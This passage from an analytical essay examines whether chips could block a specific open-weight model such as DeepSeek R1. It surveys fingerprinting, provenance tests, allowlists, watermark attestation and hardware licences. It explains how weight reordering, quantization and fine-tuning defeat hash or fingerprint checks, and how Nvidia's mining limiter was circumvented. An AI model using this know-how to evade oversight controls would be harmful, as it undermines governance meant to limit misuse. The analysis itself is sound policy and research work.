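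The second condition is partly met. Few companies design the most powerful AI chips, and one company can add a restriction by itself, as Nvidia did when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. But many other processors can run a smaller model, and open-source programs such as llama.cpp let users remove any check in the software.

Unlike AACS LA, which could withhold keys from player makers, DeepSeek has no keys to withhold from chip makers, so governments would have to impose any binding duty to block computation on its weights. A rule in one country wouldn't bind manufacturers that sell only elsewhere. Chips sold before the rule took effect could still run the weights until they wore out. The last of Godwin's remedies for old equipment is to release new works in a form that only new devices can use. For DeepSeek, that would mean encrypting the weights instead of publishing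 them.

Whether users would switch machines depends on why they want the model. Someone who needs help with spreadsheets could use another model on the same computer and might barely notice the block. In that respect, a blocked model could resemble a banknote more than a film, since many models can write a formula but no other film tells the same story. Someone who wants the blocked model for the ability that made it dangerous has no such substitute, and so has a strong reason to find a machine without the detector. Once the model is on that machine, they can use it immediately, whereas a forger who gets a banknote past the scanner still has to print a note that feels real.

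## When an altered model still counts as the same model

The argument's fourth premise is that a machine has to recognise a model in order to refuse it. Copies of R1 can't be marked after release, so a device could only examine the weights or the answers they produce. People also routinely convert the models they download to other formats, shrink them to fit smaller computers and train them further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A rule against R1 that ignored such versions would miss the ones a government had most reason to block, so whoever writes the rule has to decide which altered versions still count as R1.

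### Three meanings of "same model"

Two models are the same file if every bit matches. They compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. They are related by descent if someone made one by altering the other's weights, or made both from a common ancestor.

Computers usually compare files by their hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A device with a list of forbidden hashes could check a file quickly and would practically never block the wrong file.

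A check that compares file hashes would recognise only untouched copies. Adding a line of notes to the header of a safetensors file, or saving its weights as a GGUF file, changes the hash even though every weight stays the same. So although matching hashes mean that two files are identical, files with different hashes may still contain models with the same function or descent.

A hash can also match when the running model has changed. Many people fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights used alongside the original ones. The original file keeps its hash, but the model's outputs change.

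Checking whether two models compute the same function is much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, so a tester can compare the models only on a sample. Whether one model descends from another depends on how it was made, and a tester who wasn't there has to infer this from similarities between the two.

Comparing two models' outputs can be a poor way to tell whether one was derived from the other. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 2, a model published by Meta, with CodeLlama, a version that Meta trained further on program code. CodeLlama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two models with entirely separate origins did.

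### Different files, identical answers

A small network shows how a file can change while the function stays the same. The network takes two numbers as input and has two hidden units between the input and the output. The first unit multiplies the inputs by 1 and 2 and adds the results, and the second does the same with 3 and −1. Each unit then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The output is 4 times the first unit's result plus 5 times the second's.

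For the input (1, 1), the first unit gives 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22. A file listing the weights in order would read 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5. Swapping the hidden units, along with their output weights, changes this to 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4. The new file has a different hash, but the output is still 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22. Both versions give the same output for every other input too, because they add the same two numbers in a different order.

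The same holds for any number of hidden units. A layer of this kind computes

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each number separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that reorders a list. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the function alone, because φ treats every position alike and Pᵀ undoes P:

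W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x)

R1 and nearly all other language models are transformers, a type of network with a feed-forward layer like this one in every block. As *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out, the units in each of these layers can be reordered independently of the other layers. Llama 3.1-8B, a later Meta model, has 32 of these layers with 14,336 hidden units each. The number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits for a single layer and about 1.7 million for all 32 together. Each order makes a different file, but all the files give the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences.

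Reordering hidden units is one example of a symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the function alone. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, describe several others in transformers:

- Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, can come in any order, because the layer adds up their results.
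- Each head multiplies two tables, W_Q and W_K, to work out which earlier tokens matter. A change to one can cancel a change to the other, since (W_Q M)(M⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ for any invertible matrix M. A second pair of tables in the head has the same freedom.
- Many recent models have gated feed-forward layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies together the results of two tables. Doubling a unit's weights in the table without φ, and halving its output weights, has no effect.
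- A rotation of the whole list of numbers that passes from layer to layer has no effect either, provided that every layer's weights compensate for it.

A model's design determines which of these changes are available. For example, many models encode each token's position by rotating numbers inside the attention heads, which restricts the choice of M. The function φ also matters. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), an ordinary feed-forward layer with ReLU allows other changes besides reordering, but one with GELU, a smoother function, allows only reordering.

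### Changes that alter the answers

Most everyday changes affect a model's answers, but usually only a little. Converting weights to a format with fewer digits rounds them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625. Quantization can round much more coarsely. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes about 0.33.

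In the small network, changing the output weight from 4 to 4.01 moves the output from 22 to 22.03. In a language model, a shift like this slightly changes the score of each token. That makes no visible difference unless the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied. If they are, the altered model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can differ because each token influences the ones after it.

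Fine-tuning ranges from small adjustments to something close to a second training. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens of text, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Developers also prune models by cutting parts out. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B from Llama 3.1-8B by removing some layers and thinning out others, then training the result.

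Merging makes a new model from the weights of two others, often by averaging them. Averaging normally fails for models with separate origins, because their hidden units are in unrelated orders. Li and Shen used symmetries to line the models up first. They could then move gradually from one model's weights to the other's, and with language models of more than a billion weights, the mixtures along the way performed only slightly worse. There is no obvious point on such a path where the first model ends and the second begins, so anyone writing a rule against the first model would have to choose a cut-off.

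Distillation transfers a model's behaviour but not its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers collected from another, the teacher. A student of R1 may therefore reason much as R1 does. Zhu and colleagues count a teacher and student as independent if their weights started from different random numbers.

| Change | Same file? | Same function? | Same descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
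| Reordering hidden units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding an adapter | Yes, for the original weights | No | Yes |
| Quantization | No | Nearly | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Similar or quite different | Yes |
| Merging | No | A blend | Yes, from both parents |
| Distillation into a separate model | No | An imitation | No |

A government that wants to block R1 because of a dangerous ability is concerned with only a small part of the model's function. A rule based on descent would cover fine-tuned versions of R1 that had lost that ability as well as those that had kept it, and would miss a student model that had learned it. Researchers have still put much of their effort into testing descent, partly because developers want to know who is reusing their models.

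### Recognising descent from the weights

A fingerprint is a set of features that a tester can use to recognise a model and its descendants. Developers plant some fingerprints, but others arise naturally during training, and a tester could use these to identify a model that is already public.

Natural fingerprints exist because training starts from random weights, which influence the role each hidden unit ends up with. Fine-tuning tends to leave those roles where they are. Zhu and colleagues use this in a test that pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once. If the models have separate origins, unit 1 is as likely to pair with unit 900 as with unit 1. If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit of the same number. The test gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance.

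The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving Llemma, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰. It also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2-70B. As a check, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. The p-values for this pair were not unusually small, so similar training alone did not produce a false match.

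The test relies on the numbering of the units, so reordering them defeats it. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for gated layers, where each hidden unit has a row in two tables. They reasoned that anyone who reorders one table must reorder the other the same way, or the model's answers will change. The second test pairs up the units twice, once with each table, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

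The second test also found every related pair among the 21 models. It still worked when the researchers replaced a layer with a wider one they had trained from scratch to imitate it, which they tried for each of a model's 32 layers in turn. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had kept for Llama 3.2-3B. The test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, but its results across the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as true p-values would be.

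Other methods use features that reordering can't change. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares products of weight tables rather than the tables themselves. *ImF* (2025), a paper on planted fingerprints, explains that HuRef relies on the directions of a model's weights staying stable after initial training.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fingerprint built from singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering a table's rows doesn't change these values. The researchers summarise the values from one table in each gated layer and combine the summaries into a single fingerprint. Related models remained clearly distinguishable from unrelated ones after instruction tuning (fine-tuning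 to follow requests), quantization and pruning.

### Recognising descent from activations and answers

A tester can also compare activations, the numbers that a model's layers produce while it runs, as *REEF* (2024) does. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains that the tester gives both models the same inputs and compares their activations with a measure called centered kernel alignment. The measure is high when inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Reordering the hidden units does not change those similarities. *ImF* describes REEF as robust to repeated fine-tuning, pruning, merging and reordering.

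A company that builds a product on a published model may let customers only send prompts and read answers, so a tester can't inspect the weights or activations. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this case. The tester sends thousands of short, random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with control models known to be unrelated to it. The suspect counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

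On more than 600 models, all with 4 billion weights or fewer, the test found 80–90% of the true descendants using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts helped it find more descendants but also produced more false positives, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between models that only had similar training. On the larger of two collections, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of descendants found from 56% to 77% and lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%.

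The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls on that collection, fewer than 10% of the accusations were correct. When the test checked for one suspected parent, as a device looking for R1 would, nearly all the accusations were correct, though it missed about as many descendants as before.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use multiple-choice exam questions instead of random prompts. They look for questions to which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. Correct answers don't help identify a model because any competent model may give them. The best 40 questions form the fingerprint, and the tester asks each one four times with the options in different positions. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B shared 39 of the original's 40 answers, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B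 shared only 10.

Researchers tested the method on 56 published models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). In a separate comparison, it found 93.5% when the researchers varied how they ran the models, for example by adding role-play instructions or retrieved documents.

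Methods that rely on answers can be fragile. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, Nikolić and colleagues' method found only 19.4% of the related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. Formatting caused much of the problem, because chat models receive each question inside a template that other models don't use. Without the templates, the method found 81.6% of the pairs. The method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which tracks how answers shift when a few words of a prompt change, also found 19.4% of the pairs in the main comparison.

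*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test that gives exact p-values and needs nothing from the suspect model except text. But the tester must have the original model's training data, and either a lot of text from the suspect or the means to retrain several models. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so only DeepSeek could run the test for R1.

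Zhang and colleagues group each distilled model with the model whose weights it started from. For example, their collection includes a Mistral model distilled from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which they group with Mistral's other models. Recognising it as a Mistral model therefore counts as a success in their experiment, but would not help a device detect models distilled from R1.

### From the auditor's office to the user's machine

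A supporter of blocking could argue that if a tester can recognise Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, a device could recognise a modified R1. There is good evidence that fingerprints often survive ordinary fine-tuning, especially when the tester has the weights. False alarms need not be a problem for tests that use the weights. A device that ignored every match with a p-value above one in a trillion would still have caught all 69 related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

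But researchers designed these methods for auditors. For example, He and colleagues describe theirs as a tool for protecting ownership and for offline auditing. Casper and colleagues discuss tracing a model's origins as a way to monitor how open-weight models spread, and list it among the areas with open technical problems. An auditor can choose a suspect, obtain the whole model, work out which table is which and spend a week comparing the models. For two models the size of Llama 3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues' test compares about 206 million pairs of hidden units in each layer. An auditor can easily do that, but a device would have to do something similar for every model on its blocklist whenever somebody loaded a new file.

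Testing a model's answers takes less information, but the device has to run the model before deciding whether to allow it. Zhang and colleagues' check took 38 seconds on a data-centre GPU, with models far smaller than R1 and only one original to compare against. Checking against a blocklist of twenty models would take several minutes.

Blocking more models would also multiply false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a block on R1 alone would wrongly stop about 2,000 of the 200,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face hosted in July 2025. With twenty models on the list, an unrelated model would have roughly an 18% chance of matching at least one of them, if the errors were independent. An auditor with a suspicious result can check licences, documentation and development records before accusing anyone. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for enforcement,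 but a device that must decide immediately may have no other evidence.

Missed versions also matter more for a device than for an auditor. An auditor who catches 88% of unlicensed copies gives companies a strong reason to buy a licence. But if a device misses 12% of the altered versions of R1, people can share those versions, much as one unencrypted copy of a film can supply a whole network. The device could then stop far fewer than 88% of people.

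All these percentages come from models that people altered for ordinary reasons. Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to avoid recognition, while Zhu and colleagues' retraining of layers only approximates what a determined opponent would do. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) also describes methods that researchers have developed for deliberately removing fingerprints. An auditor may never meet a user who would try to remove one, but a block on a dangerous model is meant to stop such users.

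### Why a film is easier to recognise

A pirate can crop a film's picture or compress its sound to get a copy past a detector, but the copy is worthless if viewers no longer recognise the film. This limits how much the pirate can change, and the detector can look for whatever viewers still recognise. Cinavia's soundtrack watermark benefited from the same limit, because a camcorder recording with no usable sound would have had little appeal.

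Users never look at a model's weights, so the weights can change in any way that preserves the useful answers. Many of the answers can change too, because someone who wants R1 for one dangerous task needs it to stay good at that task and may not care what happens to the rest of its behaviour. By contrast, a viewer left with only one scene of a film would hardly have the film.

A device could instead test for the dangerous ability, whatever the model's origin. This would cover models distilled from R1 and unrelated models that could do the same harm, which may be what a government wants. But the device would have to test every new model before letting it run, and the test would have to be good enough to find abilities the user might prefer to hide.

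Recognising a model is much simpler when users want it to be recognised. Under an allowlist, a device runs only approved models, so disguising a forbidden one achieves nothing. A plain list of hashes is enough, because any altered file fails to match and stays blocked. The fourth premise therefore needs a small correction, since a machine can refuse a model by recognising only the ones it permits. However, people who make harmless changes then need new approval. If a student quantizes an approved model to fit it on a laptop, the new file won't run until somebody approves it too.

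## Making a chip refuse a model

The argument's fifth premise concerns control over the machines that could run a published model. This control is useful only if manufacturers can build machines that block the model and still do other work. They could use a blocklist of forbidden models or an allowlist of approved ones. In 2021, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, put a kind of blocklist aimed at cryptocurrency mining into its graphics cards. Researchers have since built an allowlist for language models on small devices. Whether either approach could block R1 depends partly on how much information about a model reaches the chip.

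### What information reaches the chip

To run R1 on a GPU, a program such as vLLM copies the weights into the GPU's memory as blocks of bytes. It then makes requests to the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU. Each request starts a kernel, a small program that runs on many parts of the chip at once. During inference, the kernels mostly multiply matrices.

NVIDIA's *Execution Control*, a page from its manual for programmers, lists what such a request contains, including the function to run, the number and grouping of parallel copies, the amount of shared memory and the location of the kernel's parameters. For a multiplication, the parameters would normally include the addresses and sizes of the tables. The request has no field for a model's name.

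Firmware, which runs on small processors inside the GPU, has wider access. One of these, the GPU System Processor, takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. It can reportedly access everything in the GPU, including its memory, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Firmware could therefore read R1's weights, but these are billions of numbers with no label identifying the model.

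The arithmetic circuits have even less to go on. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general form of the operation as

C = αAB + βC

where A and B are tables of numbers, α and β are single numbers, and the result replaces the old C. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the plain product of A and B. In R1, B might hold weights. In an engineering simulation, it might describe how the parts of a bridge push on one another. The circuits do the same multiplications either way.

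Outside observers can still tell broad kinds of work apart. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training from signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. They were 95% accurate across ten model designs when the operator cooperated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the electric current flowing into a GPU to detect nearly all the training that an operator had mixed in with permitted work.

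These methods identify the kind of work a chip is doing but not the particular model it is running. R1 and a version of it fine-tuned to write recipes have the same layers and the same table sizes. A computer running either would start the same kernels in the same order and draw almost the same current. Only the weights, which are the values in the tables, differ, so a chip would have to examine them to block one model and not the other.

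To refuse a model, a chip would have to find the model's weights in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one solution, in which the operator, when loading a job, declares which parts of memory hold the weights. But the paper is about operators who want to prove that they are keeping an agreement, and someone trying to run a forbidden model has no reason to make an accurate declaration. A large model is also split across several GPUs, so each holds only part of the weights. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single chip, viewed on its own, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

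A chip maker could solve some of these problems by having firmware gather the weights and test them for R1's fingerprint. However, the check would still miss some altered versions of R1 and block some unrelated models.

### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that used to pay people, called miners, for computing. Their machines put one number after another through a fixed calculation until a result met a target, and the first miner to find such a number earned coins. GPUs did this well, so miners competed with gamers for Nvidia's cards. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

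Nvidia announced its response in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Nvidia also introduced a separate range of cards for miners that had no display outputs.

In mid-March, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit on some computers by releasing a driver for developers that contained internal code, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver, which was required for cards shipped from mid-May, and extended the limit to other new cards in the same series.

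Later in 2021, a mining program called NBMiner recovered up to 70% of full speed. The RTX 3060 Ti, for example, had reached about 60 MH/s before Nvidia halved its speed, and could reach about 41 MH/s with NBMiner (Liu, *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*).

By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash had restored full mining speed on almost every limited card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reports a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti went from 77 MH/s to about 109. Two recent cards had a newer version of the limiter that still worked, and the one the site tested stayed at around 65 MH/s.

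Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) compared drivers from before and after the change. The newer driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's speed from 75 MH/s to over 103 when mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm. Miners could already produce some other currencies at full speed with the limiter in place.

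The limiter therefore had an effect for a while. Apart from the accidental release, full speed took more than a year to return, and the newest version outlasted the attack on the older ones. But Nvidia had a large technical advantage because it designed the chips, wrote the drivers and could change both.

It also didn't have to stop mining altogether. Miners earn money in proportion to their hash rate, so a card that runs at half speed may not earn back its price. Halving R1's speed would only double the wait for an answer, which would hardly deter someone who wanted help with something dangerous. A limit on R1 would therefore have to block it completely.

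### Why mining is easier to recognise than R1

All Ethereum miners had to calculate the same function, because other computers on the network checked their results and rejected wrong ones. Someone could rewrite the mining program, but it still had to produce correct results. Nobody checks R1's answers like this. Users can quantize or retrain the model, and it remains useful even if many of its answers change.

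Mining also differs from other uses of a graphics card. Ethereum's algorithm repeatedly fetched data from unpredictable places in a table of several gigabytes, which isn't typical of games. But R1 does the same kind of arithmetic as nearly every other language model, so the closest equivalent of Nvidia's limiter would be a chip that slowed all language models. Kimpson's results suggest that someone could build a detector for that, but it wouldn't help a government that wanted to block only R1.

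Errors also do less harm when the target is mining. When Nvidia slowed Ethereum Classic as well, it didn't hurt the gamers it was trying to help. But a block that mistook a hospital's model for R1 would stop work that nobody had meant to forbid.

In one respect, R1 might be easier to block than mining, because most of its users could switch to another model. Miners had a daily financial reason to defeat the limiter. Even in the spring of 2022, when prices had fallen, Tom's Hardware put the earnings of one RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day. But each improvement in mining speed came from a small group of programmers, and everyone else only had to download the result. Having fewer motivated people would make a successful attack on a block less likely, or at least slower, but it wouldn't limit how many people could use the attack afterwards.

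### Loading only certified models

With an allowlist, a chip doesn't have to recognise R1, because it blocks every model that isn't approved, much as games consoles and iPhones do with programs. The two kinds of list treat the same files quite differently:

| What someone tries to run | Blocklist that includes R1 | Allowlist that omits R1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 as DeepSeek published it | Blocked | Blocked |
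| An altered version of R1 | Blocked if the chip recognises it | Blocked |
| A private fine-tune of an approved model | Runs | Blocked until someone approves it |
| A new model unrelated to R1 | Runs | Blocked until someone approves it |
| A model still in training | Runs | Blocked unless training has an exemption |

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes an allowlist, with GPUs loading only certified models. It compares the certificates to those of secure websites, where a browser checks that a recognised organisation has issued the site a certificate before opening an encrypted connection. It suggests building the GPU's check into CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners couldn't easily avoid the check by staying with an old version.

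A GPU could check a model's certificate much as a browser checks a website's, but the check would restrict the GPU's owner, who may want to remove it. The browser's check serves its user, who doesn't want to give a password to an impostor. A safety certificate would also have to prove more than a website's certificate, which essentially shows that the site's operator controls its address. It would have to show that a model is safe, and the author acknowledges that nobody knows how to establish this conclusively.

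The post instead suggests certifying the original version of each published model, on the assumption that developers usually build in reasonable safeguards. GPUs would then block versions fine-tuned to cause harm, but they would also block harmless fine-tunes, and the author worries about how this would affect researchers and hobbyists. GPUs would also still run the original R1, which doesn't help a government that considers the original dangerous.

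One concession in the post is to require certificates only for models above a certain level of dangerous capability. To enforce this, a GPU would need a way to determine how capable an unfamiliar model is, and the weights don't come with that information. The GPU could measure the model's size instead, but small models keep improving, so a size limit would eventually exempt models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

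The author is also unsure who would issue the certificates and why Nvidia would cooperate. When Nvidia slowed mining on its gaming cards, it had other cards to sell to the miners. It would have nothing comparable to offer a company whose own model wouldn't load, except perhaps a faster route to a certificate.

Checking the certificate is the easier part. *Sentry* (2025) describes software that authenticates models and datasets on the GPU itself. By default, it hashes a model in blocks of 8,192 bytes. R1, at one byte per weight, would have about 82 million blocks, and a GPU can hash many of them at once. *Sentry* reports tests on older image and text models, including BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny compared with R1. The software is meant to help users confirm that a model is genuine, so it can rely on their cooperation.

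The forum post's author built a proof of concept using an AMD processor's security features and thinks incentives and industry agreement are harder problems than the technology. A commenter is more cautious about the technology, pointing out that Nvidia's hardware for attestation, or signed proof of what a machine is running, has probably been tested much less than Apple's and may contain undiscovered flaws.

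### AttestLLM, an allowlist for small devices

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2025) describes an allowlist for language models that ran on real hardware. Its purpose was commercial. A phone maker may tune a model for its chip and install it at the factory, and a reseller might later replace that model with another. AttestLLM lets only the maker's own model run.

An earlier system called DeepAttest did this for neural networks with millions of weights. It relied on a security feature of Intel processors, but most phones and similar devices use Arm designs. Developers also had to add DeepAttest's marks while training a network from scratch, which is impractical for a large language model.

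Size is the main difficulty. Both systems depend on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed so that the device's owner cannot read or change it. On Arm devices, this environment usually has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, while a language model may need several gigabytes. Zhang and colleagues used a software technique to enlarge the secure area to 512 megabytes. The model runs outside the secure area, which checks a few layers at a time.

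Before installing the model, the maker hides a watermark, a secret string of bits, in every layer. Layers get 20 bits on average, but those with higher peak activations get fewer because changing them does more damage. For example, if two layers share 40 bits and have peak activations of 10 and 30, the first gets 30 bits and the second gets 10.

The maker then alters each layer slightly, from M to M′, to make this quantity as small as possible:

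|WM(M′(A)) − B| + α‖M′ − M‖²

A is a stored set of inputs, M′(A) is the altered layer's output, WM is a secret table that converts the output into bits, and B is the bits that conversion should give. The first term is small when the output converts to B, and the second is small when the layer's weights have hardly changed. α sets how much the second term counts.

Quantization can damage the watermark, so the maker adjusts the weights again afterwards. In a test on the smallest model, a watermark added only before quantization kept 97% of its bits, and 87.5% of layers passed the check. Adjusting the weights both before and after quantization preserved every bit.

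The secure area requests a check after every 100 tokens the device generates. It chooses a few layers at random, copies them in, runs them on the stored inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, it blocks the model and resets the device. The model also stops if the layers don't arrive in time. A low-level program called a hypervisor monitors memory to make sure the layers under test belong to the model that is actually running.

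Checking only some layers saves time, but a check may miss a partly altered model. If a model has n layers, someone has altered t of them, and each round tests k, the probability that a round misses every altered layer is

p = C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose that 8 of 32 layers are altered and each round tests 4. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 layers from 32, and 10,626 of them include only unaltered layers. So p is 10,626 / 35,960, or about 0.296, and the alteration has a 30% chance of escaping the first round. Each round makes a new random choice, so the chance of escaping five rounds is 0.296⁵, or about 0.2%. Five rounds take 500 tokens, the length of one fairly long answer. An entirely different model would fail in the first round, because none of its layers would have the watermark.

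The tests covered six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights, in both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Every watermarked model passed and every unmarked one failed. The unmarked models still matched between 55% and 82% of the bits, so the system depends on requiring a perfect match. The watermark lowered accuracy by less than 0.2% on average. The checks slowed text generation by 8–9% and raised energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the secure area would have added 473% to the time for 4-bit models and 626% for 8-bit ones.

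This is good evidence that an allowlist can work with little overhead on a device that its maker controls. But AttestLLM assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, that nobody can tamper with the secure area, and that the watermark and its test inputs stay secret. These assumptions may suit a phone with a locked operating system, where the attacker is a dishonest reseller, but not an ordinary PC or server, whose owner chooses the operating system. Like a film player, AttestLLM also depends on hiding a secret inside a device that someone else possesses.

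One of its tests shows how an allowlist treats fine-tuning. To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on ToxicChat, a set of conversations collected for research on detecting abusive language. Every layer then failed the allowlist check. A customer who fine-tuned the model on the same data to build a better abuse filter would get the same result.

### Licences for computation

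Other researchers would put the rules inside the most powerful AI chips. Their design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), encloses a GPU and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a smaller "guarantee processor" that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add an interlock that stops the GPU from carrying out any instruction the guarantee processor hasn't permitted. If someone breaks into the case, the chip erases its secrets and can permanently disable itself. It might also need a firmware update every three months to keep working, so that its owner couldn't avoid new rules.

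One possible rule is that the chip needs a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) discusses licences for specific activities, such as very large training runs, and licences for using the chip at all. The second kind works as a remote off-switch because the licence expires and the owner has to get a new one from the authority to continue. If the authority instead had to send a command to stop, the owner could keep it from reaching the chip.

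Many of the proposed rules limit how much computing a job uses, whatever the model. The guarantee processors count the arithmetic behind each result and pass the tally on to one another. The tally is useful for policing training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But a 500-token answer from R1 takes only about 4 × 10¹³, counting two operations for each of the 37 billion weights it uses per token. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow more than 250 billion such answers.

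FlexHEG could also include an allowlist of models. A chip whose licence had expired could keep a permanent set of basic rights, which might let it work in small clusters and run particular models that an authority had signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips bought for inference could operate this way, without a licence, while developers who needed general-purpose computing would apply for one. The authority could then keep R1 from running on unlicensed chips in large clusters by not signing it.

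The proposal describes problems with this. Signatures in the basic set would be irrevocable, so that no authority could take away uses that owners had relied on. But people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. An authority that had signed R1 in 2025 couldn't cancel the approval in 2026. The permanent rules would also be hard to update, so a mistake in them might last as long as the chips.

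Petrie and colleagues deliberately leave small clusters out of FlexHEG's scope. They expect it to govern only the most computing-intensive frontier of AI, because determined people will always find some unrestricted chips. They call limits on small-scale computation "practically always largely futile". An individual running a published model on a few chips would probably count as small-scale.

They also point out that misuse may not be visible in the computation. Someone searching a program for security holes does the same calculations whether they plan to repair the holes or exploit them, so blocking the model would stop both uses.

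Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEGs conceptual and recommends working on simpler offline licences in parallel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

### The costs of blocking by default

An allowlist is strong because it blocks every unfamiliar model, but most unfamiliar models are harmless. Hugging Face hosted 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and approving them at one hour each would take about a hundred people a year. An hour probably isn't enough to judge whether a model is safe, and the total doesn't include companies' private models.

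Private models, such as one a hospital fine-tunes on patients' records or a bank on its internal documents, raise another difficulty. An exact file can be approved from its hash, which reveals almost nothing, but judging whether the model is safe requires access to it, or at least a way to query it. Petrie and colleagues hope that secure chips could run such tests without revealing the weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer. Even so, the hospital would have to repeat the process whenever it updated the model.

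Training can't work under a simple allowlist because each step changes the weights. A training run of a million steps produces a million versions of the model, and nobody could approve them in advance. Researchers would need exempt chips. But every training step begins by running the current weights on some data, which is the same arithmetic as inference, so a chip that can train unapproved models can also run them. The allowlist's effectiveness would therefore depend on who held the exempt chips.

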